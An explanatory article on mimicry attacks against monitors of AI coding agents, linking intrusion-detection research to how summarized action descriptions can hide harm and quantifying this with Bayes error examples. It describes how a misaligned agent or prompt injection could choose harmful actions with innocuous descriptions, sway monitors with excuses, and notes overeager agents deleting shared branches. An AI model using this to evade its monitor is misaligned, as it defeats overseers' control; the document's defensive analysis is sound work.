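# Mimicry attacks against monitors that judge AI agents from summarized actions

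## Why monitors read descriptions of actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. Developers now leave agents running for hours at a time, often with a monitor, which is a second model or program that reads text about the agent's actions and allows, blocks or flags them. The monitor usually can't directly inspect the files a command will change or the server that will receive the data, so the accuracy of its verdict is limited by the text it reads.

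This allows a mimicry attack, in which harmful behaviour is arranged so that what the monitor sees looks normal. The term comes from older research on detecting intruders in computer systems. The attack can succeed even against a monitor with excellent judgement, because sound reasoning about a misleading description still leads to the wrong verdict.

### From a tool call to its effect

A developer might make a harmless request, such as asking an agent to delete an old Git branch. Git is a program that records successive versions of files and lets people work on separate lines of development, called branches. The old branch contains a new login page that the developer finished in spring and has already merged into the main version.

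Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an agent as a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a request to use a tool, and the tool's output joins the conversation for the next step. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the model writes a structured request and other code performs the operation. Here the request names the command line as the tool and gives the deletion command as its argument. An action is one such tool call, with its arguments.

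The monitor judges an action after the agent requests it and before it runs. Software around the agent prepares a rendering, the text that the monitor receives in place of the action and its effect. The rendering could be the whole transcript: the user's messages, everything the agent wrote, and every tool call and result. More often, the software applies a filter, a fixed rule that keeps some parts of the record and drops others, or asks a language model for a summary, such as "the agent deletes a finished branch". The monitor reads the rendering and returns a verdict. If the verdict is to allow the action, the software runs the command and Git removes the branch from the project, which is the action's effect.

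The command's effect also depends on the state of the project. *Branch management*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, explains that deleting a branch loses nothing once its work is part of another branch, and that the ordinary delete command fails on a branch with unmerged work. Git also has a forced deletion that skips this check. Two deletions can therefore look almost the same even though one destroys a week of somebody's work. Information about whether the login branch holds unmerged work reaches the monitor only if someone looked it up and the filter or summary kept it.

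### Why a monitor sees less than the whole record

The most obvious reason is to save time and computation. A monitor that checks every action also has to read about the harmless ones, which are nearly all of them. *StateMirror* (2026), which proposes a fast check for tool calls that rest on false assumptions about a coding project, compared its check with language-model judges. The judges had median delays of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action and used 1,900 to 19,200 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) each time. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a single call to a monitor took 33 seconds, while the three agents under study needed about 6, 9 and 30 seconds for their own turns. The monitor used at least four times as much computation as the agent's turn. Both papers promote a less demanding alternative to such monitors, so their comparisons call for some caution, and processing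 24 calls together cut the 33 seconds to about 3 seconds of processor time per call. Some of the time and computation also goes to the monitor's own reasoning, which a shorter description does not remove. Still, few developers would accept delays of this size before every command. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a compromise in which file reads and most edits inside the project skip the monitor. For other actions, the software sends the monitor part of the transcript along with the pending action.

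Models also accept only a limited amount of text at once, their context window, and a long session can exceed it. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code then falls back on asking the user, and a run with nobody present aborts. Anthropic suggests compacting the conversation, which replaces it with a shorter version. However, the monitor checks the transcript each time for limits the user has set, such as an earlier "don't push", and Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it.

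The length limit is even tighter for anyone reviewing many sessions together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic handled this for a product that lets Claude operate a computer. A language model summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, where a model can look for patterns across them. For the longest interactions, the summary is well under one per cent of the original length.

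Sumers and colleagues note that having people read traffic that no classifier flagged raises privacy concerns and is impractical at that scale. Summaries help reviewers find the few interactions that look suspicious. Summarizing does not make the content less sensitive, and Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries and the originals.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways that the extra text in a transcript can mislead a monitor. The agent's own prose may contain a persuasive excuse, for example that the user had implicitly approved the step. Tool results may contain a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions intended to redirect an agent that reads them. Anthropic therefore withholds both from its monitor. In the branch example, however, the list of merged branches is a tool result, so withholding it also removes the fact that distinguishes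 a safe deletion from one that loses work.

### Checks before an action and reviews afterwards

A monitor has to check an action before execution to prevent harm, because a later review can only limit it. Some harm is irreversible. As Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall data that has already left the system. For each harmful session, their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts marks the stretch between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the overall goal. The median length of this stretch was ten messages in sessions where a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and two in sessions with a prompt injection. A monitor that reads the record every few minutes would miss the stretch in prompt-injection sessions entirely.

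Even monitors that recognised the harm often flagged it at the wrong time. With false alarms limited to one harmless session in ten, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the sessions with split-up goals, but placed their first flag inside the marked stretch in only 14% to 50% of them. Almost all of the difference came from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

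Reviews done after an action can include its actual effect, which a rendering made before execution can only predict. They can also compare many sessions. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which could be a routine interface test or one click in a fraud against advertisers. No amount of detail about the single click would show which it was, but a few hundred similar clicks from one account might.

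### From human approval to automatic review

People were the first to review agents' actions, and many still do. The agent stops, shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this can happen with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, but a separate reviewing agent handled them instead. It approved 713 and denied 7, and after 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue. When users have to answer the requests themselves, some switch the restrictions off, while others write standing permissions so broad that any Python program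 may run, or approve commands they do not understand.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are evidently capable of refusing. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews.

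An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so the study may well understate how careful developers are in their own work. The test environment less easily explains the decline over a session, because real work brings just as many prompts.

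In this experiment, the testers and the automatic monitor both judged honest descriptions whose wording made the danger plain. The 89% therefore measures attention to visible danger and provides little evidence about whether a harmful action would be noticed if its description looked ordinary.

Human reviewers also rely on substitutes for the agent's work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found them settling for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it still judges a substitute for the agent's work.

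### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and the old branch can illustrate each of them.

The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one real case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In an honest mistake, the agent is wrong about the facts and believes, for example, that a colleague's branch is its own. In a prompt injection, a file or web page that the agent reads contains an instruction to delete the branch, and the agent follows it. A misaligned model deletes the branch because doing so serves a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not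 see this last case in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

Harm can come from overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection or misalignment, and only the last two need involve anyone who wants to deceive. An overeager agent may sincerely describe its work as removing stale branches. In all four cases, the monitor reads the same words, "the agent removes stale branches". If the description omits that the branches sit on a shared server, or that two of them hold unmerged work, the monitor can't see the harm, whatever caused it. Intent affects how often this happens, because a description hides an honest mistake only by accident, while an adversary who knows what descriptions leave out can exploit the omission deliberately. Better descriptions are therefore worth having even for a developer who thinks scheming models are unlikely.

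### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. If the monitor lets 3 of the 20 through, its false-negative rate is 15%. If it also blocks 49 of the 980 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is 5%. Even at that rate, about three quarters of the 66 blocked actions are harmless. A single accuracy figure is of little use here, because a monitor that allowed everything would be right 98% of the time and have a false-negative rate of 100%.

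Making a monitor stricter usually lowers its false-negative rate but raises its false-positive rate, so comparing monitors makes sense only when their false-positive rates are similar. Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. The same monitor's false-negative rate was 17% on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour (about nine missed actions) and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company. The false-negative rate differed threefold between these two sets, so a low rate on a test set doesn't guarantee a low rate on actions that someone has chosen because their descriptions look harmless.

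OpenAI's developers acknowledge that red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) found cases where their reviewer could be misled into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intent might produce a request that looks benign, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. These risks raise the questions of whether a capable agent can make a harmful action seem harmless to its monitor, and which renderings of the action make that harder.

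## Mimicry attacks in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced similar questions about human intruders more than twenty years ago. An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of an attack and alerts an administrator. Some systems look for signs of known attacks. Others use anomaly detection, which means they learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. This lets them catch new attacks, but it also gives intruders a reason to imitate normal activity if they know what the system counts as normal.

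### Learning what a program normally does

A running program has to ask the operating system to open a file or send data, and each such request is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) reasoned that programs damage a system by making system calls, and built a detector that watches only those calls. They modeled it on the immune system, which tells the body's own material from foreign material without a list of every possible germ.

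During training, the detector records the calls that a program makes in ordinary use, slides a window along the record one call at a time, and stores every short run of calls that appears in the window. The best-known window length is six. After training, the detector slides the same window along each new record, or trace, and counts a mismatch whenever a run is missing from its database. A burst of mismatches suggests that the program is doing something unusual, perhaps on an intruder's behalf. The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, which is a slightly looser test. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji switched to whole runs of ten calls in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

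Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The resulting database had only about 1,500 entries, which they estimated covered 0.00005% of all possible patterns. The database has to be small, because one that contained every possible pattern would never produce a mismatch. When they compared other common programs with sendmail's database, roughly 5% to 32% of those programs' patterns failed to match. The method also detected several known attacks.

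They restricted the method to programs with special privileges, partly because such programs do a narrower range of things than human users do. They also ignored the arguments of each call, which specify, for example, which file to open and whether to read or change it. They simplified deliberately, to see how far the simplest assumption would go, and acknowledged that some intrusions might show up only in what they had left out.

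At first, nobody knew why windows shorter than six calls worked less well. Tan and Maxion repeated the experiments in *Why 6?* (2002) and traced the number to a single recorded attack, whose shortest unfamiliar run was six calls long. Shorter windows missed that attack, so six became the recommended minimum. A different attack in the test data could have led to a different minimum.

### When an undetected attack exists

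Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an intruder who understands such a detector could do harm without setting it off. Other researchers had already found ways past detectors that watch network traffic, but few had studied how to evade detectors that run on the computer itself. Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder has taken control of a program without making any unusual system call, and can guess most of the detector's database because the same software behaves much the same on similar machines.

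They then turned the question into a comparison of two sets. Let Σ be the set of system calls and Σ* the set of all finite sequences of them, so that every trace belongs to Σ*. A is the set of traces in Σ* that the detector accepts without an alarm. M is the set of traces in Σ* that achieve the attacker's goal, and it usually has many members, because there are many ways to do the same harm. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when

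A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one trace belongs to both sets.

This condition does little more than restate the problem, but it is useful because a computer can check it when A and M are both regular languages. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise by reading one item at a time. The machine for A only has to store the last five calls. When the next call arrives, the machine looks up the run of six in the database. If the run is there, the machine drops the oldest call and continues. Otherwise it enters an alarm state that it never leaves. With about 180 kinds of system call, there are almost 190 billion possible runs of five, but real programs use so few of them that the machine typically has a few thousand states. The machine for M needs only about six states to track how much of the attack is complete.

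A search program can then run the two machines side by side on the same calls. Each pair of states, one from each machine, is a state of a combined machine, which has at most a few tens of thousands of states. The search starts at the moment of the break-in and explores every pair it can reach. If it reaches a pair where the attack is complete and no alarm has gone off, the path to that pair is an undetected attack. If it finds no such pair, A ∩ M is empty and every trace in M would raise an alarm. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the search took less than a second.

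An empty result is good news for the defender, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include in M.

### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tried their method on pH, a detector by Anil Somayaji and Forrest that slows a program down as mismatches accumulate. They chose it mainly because it was the only system whose full source code they could get. They trained it on a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on the server.

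The first search for a disguised version of the attack treated even one mismatch as an alarm, and it found nothing. The attack relied on three system calls that no path through the database could reach, so any version that used them would cause at least one mismatch. On this result alone, pH would have looked safe against this attack, at least at its strictest setting.

Wagner and Soto then reconsidered what the attacker needed. Two of the three calls served only to give the intruder an interactive session, and the third was easy to avoid. An intruder who wanted only to make one lasting change to the system's list of accounts needed none of the three. Wagner and Soto redefined M around this goal and tried variations for a few hours until the search found a trace with zero mismatches. Administrators can adjust how many mismatches pH tolerates before it raises an alarm, but no setting would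 have caught this trace.

The test has limits, most of which Wagner and Soto list themselves. They checked the trace with stide, a related detector that is stricter than pH, and never ran the disguised attack against a live machine. They used one attack on one server program, and did not measure how accurately an outsider could predict the database. In their view, the result shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

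The disguise was possible because the detector ignored the arguments and return values of system calls. Without the arguments, opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. Without the return values, which show whether a call succeeded, a call that failed and changed nothing still counted as part of the normal pattern. An attacker could therefore surround the harmful calls with ineffective ones until every run of calls looked familiar, and Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as such padding. A monitor for AI agents would be in a similar position if an agent deleted a Git branch and the monitor learned only that the agent had run Git, not which branch the command named, whether it forced the deletion or whether it worked.

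An intruder can do harm without making any suspicious system calls. Wagner and Soto imagine an intruder altering an email program so that it changes "is" to "isn't" in every third message from the company's chief executive. The program makes the same system calls as before, but with different message content.

Because of these gaps, they advised that a detector examine arguments, note which calls fail and with what error, and keep its database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. They also asked anyone proposing a new detector to analyse how an attacker might evade it and to publish the code so that others can test it.

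### Models of arguments

*Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) describes a detector that judges each system call by its arguments and ignores the order of calls, which is almost the reverse of Forrest's approach. For a file name, it checks the length, the mix of characters and the structure. For values that normally come from a short list, such as user identities, it checks whether the value is on the list.

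They compared it with four earlier detectors on a well-known collection of computer activity recorded in 1999, which contained 25 attacks that exploited programming flaws to gain privileges. The new detector found all 25 and raised 39 false alarms in 127,635 system calls. A detector of Forrest's type missed 3 and raised 208 false alarms. The extra information reduced both missed attacks and false alarms in this comparison.

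Mutz and colleagues also tested an attack on the file server that Wagner and Soto had used. The detector flagged 86 of its calls. They argue that padding the attack with other calls would not have hidden any of the 86, because the detector judges each call separately. They are right about padding, but 84 of the 86 alarms concerned a single kind of call, which Wagner and Soto had stopped using when they changed the attacker's goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the detector would catch the changed version, although a model of call arguments ought to rate it as unusual when a file server suddenly opens the password file for writing.

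Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might evade the detector by imitating normal arguments as well. They suggest combining it with a detector of sequences. The attacker would then need a trace that belongs to M and to the accepted sets of both detectors, which leaves fewer possibilities and perhaps none.

### Call-stack information

Other researchers tried to record where in a program each system call came from. A running program keeps a call stack, which lists the functions it has started but not finished and where each will return. Code that an intruder inserted would normally leave the wrong entries on the stack.

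But the call stack sits in memory that the intruder can change. Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (2004), demonstrated that an intruder can forge its contents, which earlier work had largely dismissed as a possibility. They still recommend that detectors always check the call stack, because having to forge it makes attacks harder. For one configuration of the Apache web server, they searched exhaustively for the shortest undetected form of a common attack. It needed 28 system calls when the detector checked the call stack and stored one previous step. When the detector stored two or more, no undetected form existed. Forged entries also take up space, and an intruder often has little room for inserted code. The checks increased the running time of a large computing job by just under 6%.

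Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) weakened this defence further in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*. Many people believed that an intruder could get at most one system call past a monitor that checks the call stack, because control then returns to the genuine program. Most attacks need several calls, so Kruegel and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for ways to regain control after a call. They used it to evade two published monitors in three sample programs. They also tested it on three widely used servers, starting from 100 randomly chosen points in the code of each, and it found a way to regain control from 83, 93 and 88 of them. These figures do not show that a complete attack would have succeeded from each point. An intruder who can regain control repeatedly only has to imitate a normal order of calls, as in Wagner and Soto's original problem.

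Kruegel and colleagues trace the underlying weakness to how much freedom the defences leave attackers. The monitors checked system calls closely, but the intruder could still rewrite most of the program's memory. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) replied in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* that a defender can defeat this particular attack by analysing the program's code in advance and mapping the paths it can take.

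Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, thought that the contest had distracted the field. Somayaji had an interest in the matter because he had helped write pH, but the objection is serious. A detector that examines more details needs more training before it has seen the normal combinations, and until then harmless new behaviour sets off false alarms. Detectors that work out the permitted behaviour from a program's code avoid this problem, since an untampered program always follows its own code. For the same reason, they miss attacks that use the program's legitimate paths, such as those that exploit a flaw in how it checks a user's identity. Inoue and Somayaji point out that most of the attacks in Forrest's 1996 paper exploited coding errors and dangerous features without inserting any code. A detector could therefore resist mimicry better but notice fewer ordinary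 attacks.

The same trade-off applies to AI agents, whose users sometimes switch off restrictions that interrupt them too often.

### Provenance graphs

More recent detectors use a much richer record, the provenance graph. Each point in the graph is a program, file or network connection, and each line is an event involving two of them. The graph could show, for instance, that the program now sending out data was started by a web browser that had just contacted an unknown server. Padding should be less useful against these detectors, because whatever an intruder does remains connected to the break-in.

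Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), tested five detectors of this type on over 100 recorded attack samples. All five detected the original attacks. When the researchers added imitations of ordinary activity and left the attacks themselves unchanged, every sample escaped every detector at its standard settings. The 100% evasion rate is less general than it appears, because 100 of the samples repeated one attack. The researchers also had to build three of the detectors themselves, because the original code was unavailable, no longer ran or served a narrower purpose. Still, the evasion worked against five detectors that operate in different ways.

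The detectors all failed because they discard much of the graph's history. A busy computer produces millions of events, so each detector reduces the graph to a fixed-length list of numbers and compares those lists. StreamSpot, one of the five, replaces the name of every file and program with its general type, and the password file is recorded only as a file. Unicorn covers no more than three steps from any point, so activity further away is no longer linked to the break-in. Because both describe the graph as a whole, a large volume of ordinary activity shrinks the attack's share of the description. ProvDetector keeps only the 20 most unusual paths through the graph, and unusual but harmless paths can displace the attack.

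How much activity an attacker had to imitate depended on how the detector reduced the data. In one set of recordings, where harmless graphs averaged 295,000 events, it took about 40,000 extra events to evade StreamSpot or Unicorn, and about 9,000 to evade ProvDetector. Goyal and colleagues expect the figure for ProvDetector to stay the same even for recordings that cover months or years, because it always keeps the same number of paths. A monitor that reads a fixed number of highlights from a long session could have the same weakness, however well it judges those highlights.

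Evasion was less complete under harder conditions. When Goyal and colleagues doubled the length of ProvDetector's paths without changing the attacks, 86% of the attempts succeeded. They also staged a live attack without access to the victim's logs, so they had to guess what normal browsing on that machine looked like. None of the three detectors in this trial raised an alarm. Some of the imitation browsing appeared among ProvDetector's 20 most unusual paths, but it looked legitimate, and the researchers doubt an analyst would have recognised the attack from it.

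As a remedy, they suggest judging smaller parts of the graph separately, so that ordinary activity in one part can't dilute an attack in another. More recent work gives this some support. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) observe that newer detectors assess individual points in the graph and consider their meaning, their surroundings and the order of events. Evasions that rely only on how often events occur are less effective against these detectors. *MirGuard* (2025) proposes a detector designed to withstand manipulated graphs. Neither paper rules out a disguise designed for the newer detectors.

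### Where the comparison with language models holds

The closest parallel with monitors of AI agents is missing information. Forrest's detector had no access to system call arguments, and StreamSpot discarded file names. Even a highly intelligent language model given the same records could not have determined which file a program had opened. When defenders added information to the record, it usually made attacks harder or left attackers with fewer options, even when it did not stop them. This is a reason to expect that better renderings will also help monitors of AI agents.

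Wagner and Soto's change of goal is also relevant to monitoring AI agents. Their first search correctly found that every version of the attack in M would cause at least one mismatch, but an attack with a slightly different harmful goal then caused none. A developer who tests a monitor on one harmful goal may likewise learn little about whether it catches similar ones, especially if the agent can choose among them.

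The comparison is weaker for judgement. pH did not assess harm and accepted whatever resembled its training data. A language model can recognise a destructive command it has never seen and compare it with what the user asked for. Surrounding a harmful step with familiar ones should therefore be less effective, provided that the harmful step is visible in the rendering. However, an agent's excuses can sway a language model, whereas they could not affect pH because it checked only system calls.

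The sets A and M are also harder to define. Whether deleting a Git branch belongs in M depends on what the user wanted and whether the branch holds unmerged work, which the sequence of commands alone doesn't reveal. For A, the database of pH was a fixed list, but a language model's verdict can depend on the exact wording and on everything else in its context. The verdict may also differ between two runs on the same text, and it can change whenever the developer updates the model, so nobody can turn such a monitor into a machine with a few thousand states and search it in under a second.

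That leaves the attacker without a quick and certain method, though trial and error is still possible. It also deprives the defender of a means of proof. Wagner and Soto's search found nothing, which proved that every trace in M would cause at least one mismatch. No comparable proof is available for a language-model monitor, so the developer has to estimate the false-negative rate from the attacks that testers thought of.

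## What a description can hide from any monitor

Simple arithmetic can prove that some of a monitor's mistakes are unavoidable. If a harmful action and a harmless one have exactly the same description, every monitor has to treat them alike.

### The smallest possible error

Let x be an action together with everything that determines whether it does harm, such as the state of the project and what the user asked for. A rendering is a function r that turns each x into a description d = r(x), and the monitor receives only d. In the branch example, the safe deletion and the destructive one are different values of x, but r may map both to "the agent deletes an old branch".

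Let P(harmful, d) be the probability that an action is harmful and has the description d, and P(harmless, d) the probability that it is harmless and has that description. If the monitor allows everything described as d, it is wrong about the harmful actions, with probability P(harmful, d). If it blocks everything described as d, it is wrong about the harmless ones, with probability P(harmless, d). A monitor that sometimes allows and sometimes blocks the same description ends up between these two values. The best choice for each description is therefore the smaller of the two, and adding them up gives the smallest possible error:

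E = Σ_d min(P(harmful, d), P(harmless, d)).

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. It is zero only if no description covers both harmful and harmless actions. The formula does not depend on the monitor, so the limit is the same for a fixed rule, a language model or a person. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing data before classifying it never lowers the Bayes error. The proof also covers random processing, which matters because a language model may give the same action different summaries.

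An experiment in *The Agent Knew* shows the extreme case. Each of its 24 task templates has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of company policy or a ticket's status, that decides whether the agent may take a certain action. The two versions look the same until that fact appears in the record. Before then, attempts to predict violations scored between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The design guaranteed this result, so it mainly confirms that no other clue had leaked in. Once the fact was in the record and the agent was about to act, a predictor that used the agent's internal activity scored 0.94, and monitors that read only text did about as well.

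### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor's software has only three descriptions for them. "The agent edits project files" covers 900 harmless actions and 2 harmful ones. "The agent uploads a file" covers 80 harmless and 5 harmful, and "the agent changes access permissions" covers 10 harmless and 3 harmful.

The formula gives a minimum of 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 mistakes, or 1% of all actions. But harmless actions outnumber harmful ones under every description, so the monitor that achieves this minimum allows everything and misses every harmful action. Counting mistakes this way gives a leaked customer database the same weight as an unnecessary interruption.

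A developer who disagrees can multiply the harmful terms by a weight before taking each minimum. If one missed harmful action is as bad as 100 unnecessary blocks, allowing the uploads is as bad as 500 unnecessary blocks, while blocking them causes 80, so the monitor should block them. It should also block the permission changes (300 against 10) but allow the file edits (200 against 900). The same decisions are best for any weight between 16 and 450.

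This monitor misses 2 of the 10 harmful actions (a false-negative rate of 20%) and blocks 90 of the 990 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 9.1%). No monitor that reads only these three descriptions can have a lower false-positive rate without missing more harmful actions.

Now suppose the rendering also shows where each upload goes. Of the harmless uploads, 76 go to the company's own server. The other 4 and all 5 harmful uploads go to outside addresses. The monitor can now allow uploads to the company's server, which reduces its false positives to 14 of 990, or 1.4%, but it still misses 20% of the harm.

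| The rendering shows | The monitor blocks | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Kind of action | Permission changes | 70% | 1.0% |
| Kind of action | Permission changes, all uploads | 20% | 9.1% |
| Kind of action, destination | Permission changes, outside uploads | 20% | 1.4% |

For a developer who can accept false alarms on only 1% or 2% of harmless actions, including the destination in the description reduces the share of harm missed from about 70% to 20%. The unweighted Bayes error barely shows this improvement, falling only from 10 mistakes to 9.

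### Details that cost nothing to drop

A longer description isn't always better, even in theory. According to *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, processing leaves the Bayes error unchanged exactly when it never gives the same description to a case that is more likely harmful and one that is more likely harmless. With a weight of 100, the rendering in the example could use one description for both permission changes and outside uploads without making the monitor's decisions worse, because the monitor blocks both anyway.

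The weight determines which details can be dropped without worsening the best possible result. Merging all three original descriptions into "the agent did something" leaves the minimum plain count at 10 mistakes, but with a weight of 100, it raises the minimum weighted count from 290 to 990.

*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) points out that a transformation can reduce the data to as many values as there are classes without raising the Bayes error. A one-word summary could therefore be enough for a monitor, if the word were always as accurate as the best possible verdict. A summary that short moves the difficult judgement from the monitor to the summarizer.

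### When the agent chooses its actions

These percentages will hold for future harmful actions only if those actions are spread over the descriptions in the same way as past ones. That is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes, but not for a misaligned agent or the author of a prompt injection, who can choose how to cause harm.

In the example, two harmful file edits have a description that the monitor allows. If the agent knows that edits pass and either one would serve its goal, it will choose one of them every time. The monitor then misses every attempt, although its average false-negative rate was 20%. In Wagner and Soto's terms, A ∩ M is not empty, which requires only one harmful action with an allowed description.

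Adding the destination of uploads does not help the monitor stop these two edits. It would have to block all 902 edits, or the rendering would have to include a fact that separates the two from the other 900, perhaps which file changed. A developer who judged renderings by average error rates would add the destination, see false alarms fall sharply, and might never look at the description that a deliberate attacker would use. Against such an attacker, the most useful details are often those that distinguish between actions that share a description the monitor always allows.

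The worst case still depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants to send data out of the company gains little from an edit that only corrupts a file. The agent also has to know or guess which descriptions will pass the monitor, and a developer can make that harder by ending the session after the monitor blocks an action, so the agent can't keep trying.

Human attackers do adapt in this way. The ready-made attack that Wagner and Soto studied included, by default, steps for escaping a common restriction on which files a program can reach. They concluded that once a weak defence becomes widespread, attackers routinely build in a way around it. A monitor's false-negative rate can therefore rise even if nobody changes the monitor. Pramod and colleagues similarly expect their own benchmark to overestimate safety, because no list of harms is complete and a real adversary can devise attacks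 that the test doesn't include.

### Changing the features and changing the program

An attacker needs an action that does the intended harm but has an acceptable description. Malware research has examined how hard it is to meet both conditions. A malware classifier typically reads a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, much as a monitor reads a description of an agent's action.

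*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025; first version 2019) separates the feature space, which contains every possible list of features, from the problem space, which contains real programs. An attack in the feature space only has to find a list that the classifier accepts. A real attacker needs a working program with that list, and usually can't calculate the program from the list.

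Any change to the program has to satisfy four conditions. The attacker must be able to make it, the program must keep its harmful function, the result must look plausible, and the change must survive routine clean-up such as the removal of redundant code. Changes also have side effects. For example, code borrowed from another program needs supporting code, which adds unintended features that may make the program look more or less suspicious.

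Cortellazzi and colleagues prove that an undetected version of a malicious program can exist only if the classifier accepts some list of features that the conditions permit. Such a list isn't sufficient, because there may be no working program with those features. They also prove that an undetected version does exist if the classifier accepts a permitted list and the attacker can produce every permitted list by changing the program. An attacker who can freely change only some of the features can restrict the search to those.

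An AI agent can describe a command in any words without changing what the command does. It has much less freedom to change the destination of an upload if the data must reach a particular server and the monitor's software reads the address from the action itself. When a rendering contains both the explanation and the destination, its strength depends on how the monitor uses them. If a good explanation can outweigh a suspicious destination, the agent needs to change only the explanation.

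Cortellazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, a classifier that records which components, permissions and web addresses an Android app contains, without running the app. They also tested a hardened version that spreads its decision over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. Their data covered about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 ordinary malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 (missing 10%) and the hardened version detected 4,108 (missing 31%).

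The researchers then added parts of harmless apps to the malicious apps that each classifier had detected. Against each classifier, every modified app passed as harmless except where the researchers' software failed. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds. The hardened version forced them to change more features, but the resulting apps were similar, by measures such as size, to those that evaded the original. Counting changed features had therefore overstated the protection from hardening.

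The classifiers recorded that the added parts were present but lacked the important fact that those parts never ran. The 100% success rate is a worst case, because the researchers assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier, and both classifiers are far simpler than a language model.

One possible defence is a classifier in which extra features can only increase suspicion, so adding harmless material never helps an attacker. Cortellazzi and colleagues note that in an earlier test on Windows malware, this approach reduced detection by 13% on average and produced many false positives.

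### Three ways to miss a harmful action

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by what it sees, when it runs and how it scores what it sees. A monitor can fail in each of these respects, and the remedies differ.

If the rendering omits the fact that made an action harmful, a better model won't help, and the rendering has to include that fact. A developer can check for this by writing a harmful case and a harmless case that differ only in the deciding fact, then comparing their renderings. If the two texts are the same, no monitor can tell the cases apart. Such pairs are often easy to write, whereas nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate the Bayes error for a real agent.

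If the texts differ in a way that reveals the harm and the monitor still allows the action, its judgement is at fault. A more capable model, clearer instructions or a stricter threshold may then help. Pramod and colleagues found that instructions can matter a great deal. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 on the same scale from guessing to perfect ranking, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52. The harmless sessions in this test also contained hidden instructions, but the agent had refused them, so the presence of suspicious content did not distinguish them from the harmful sessions.

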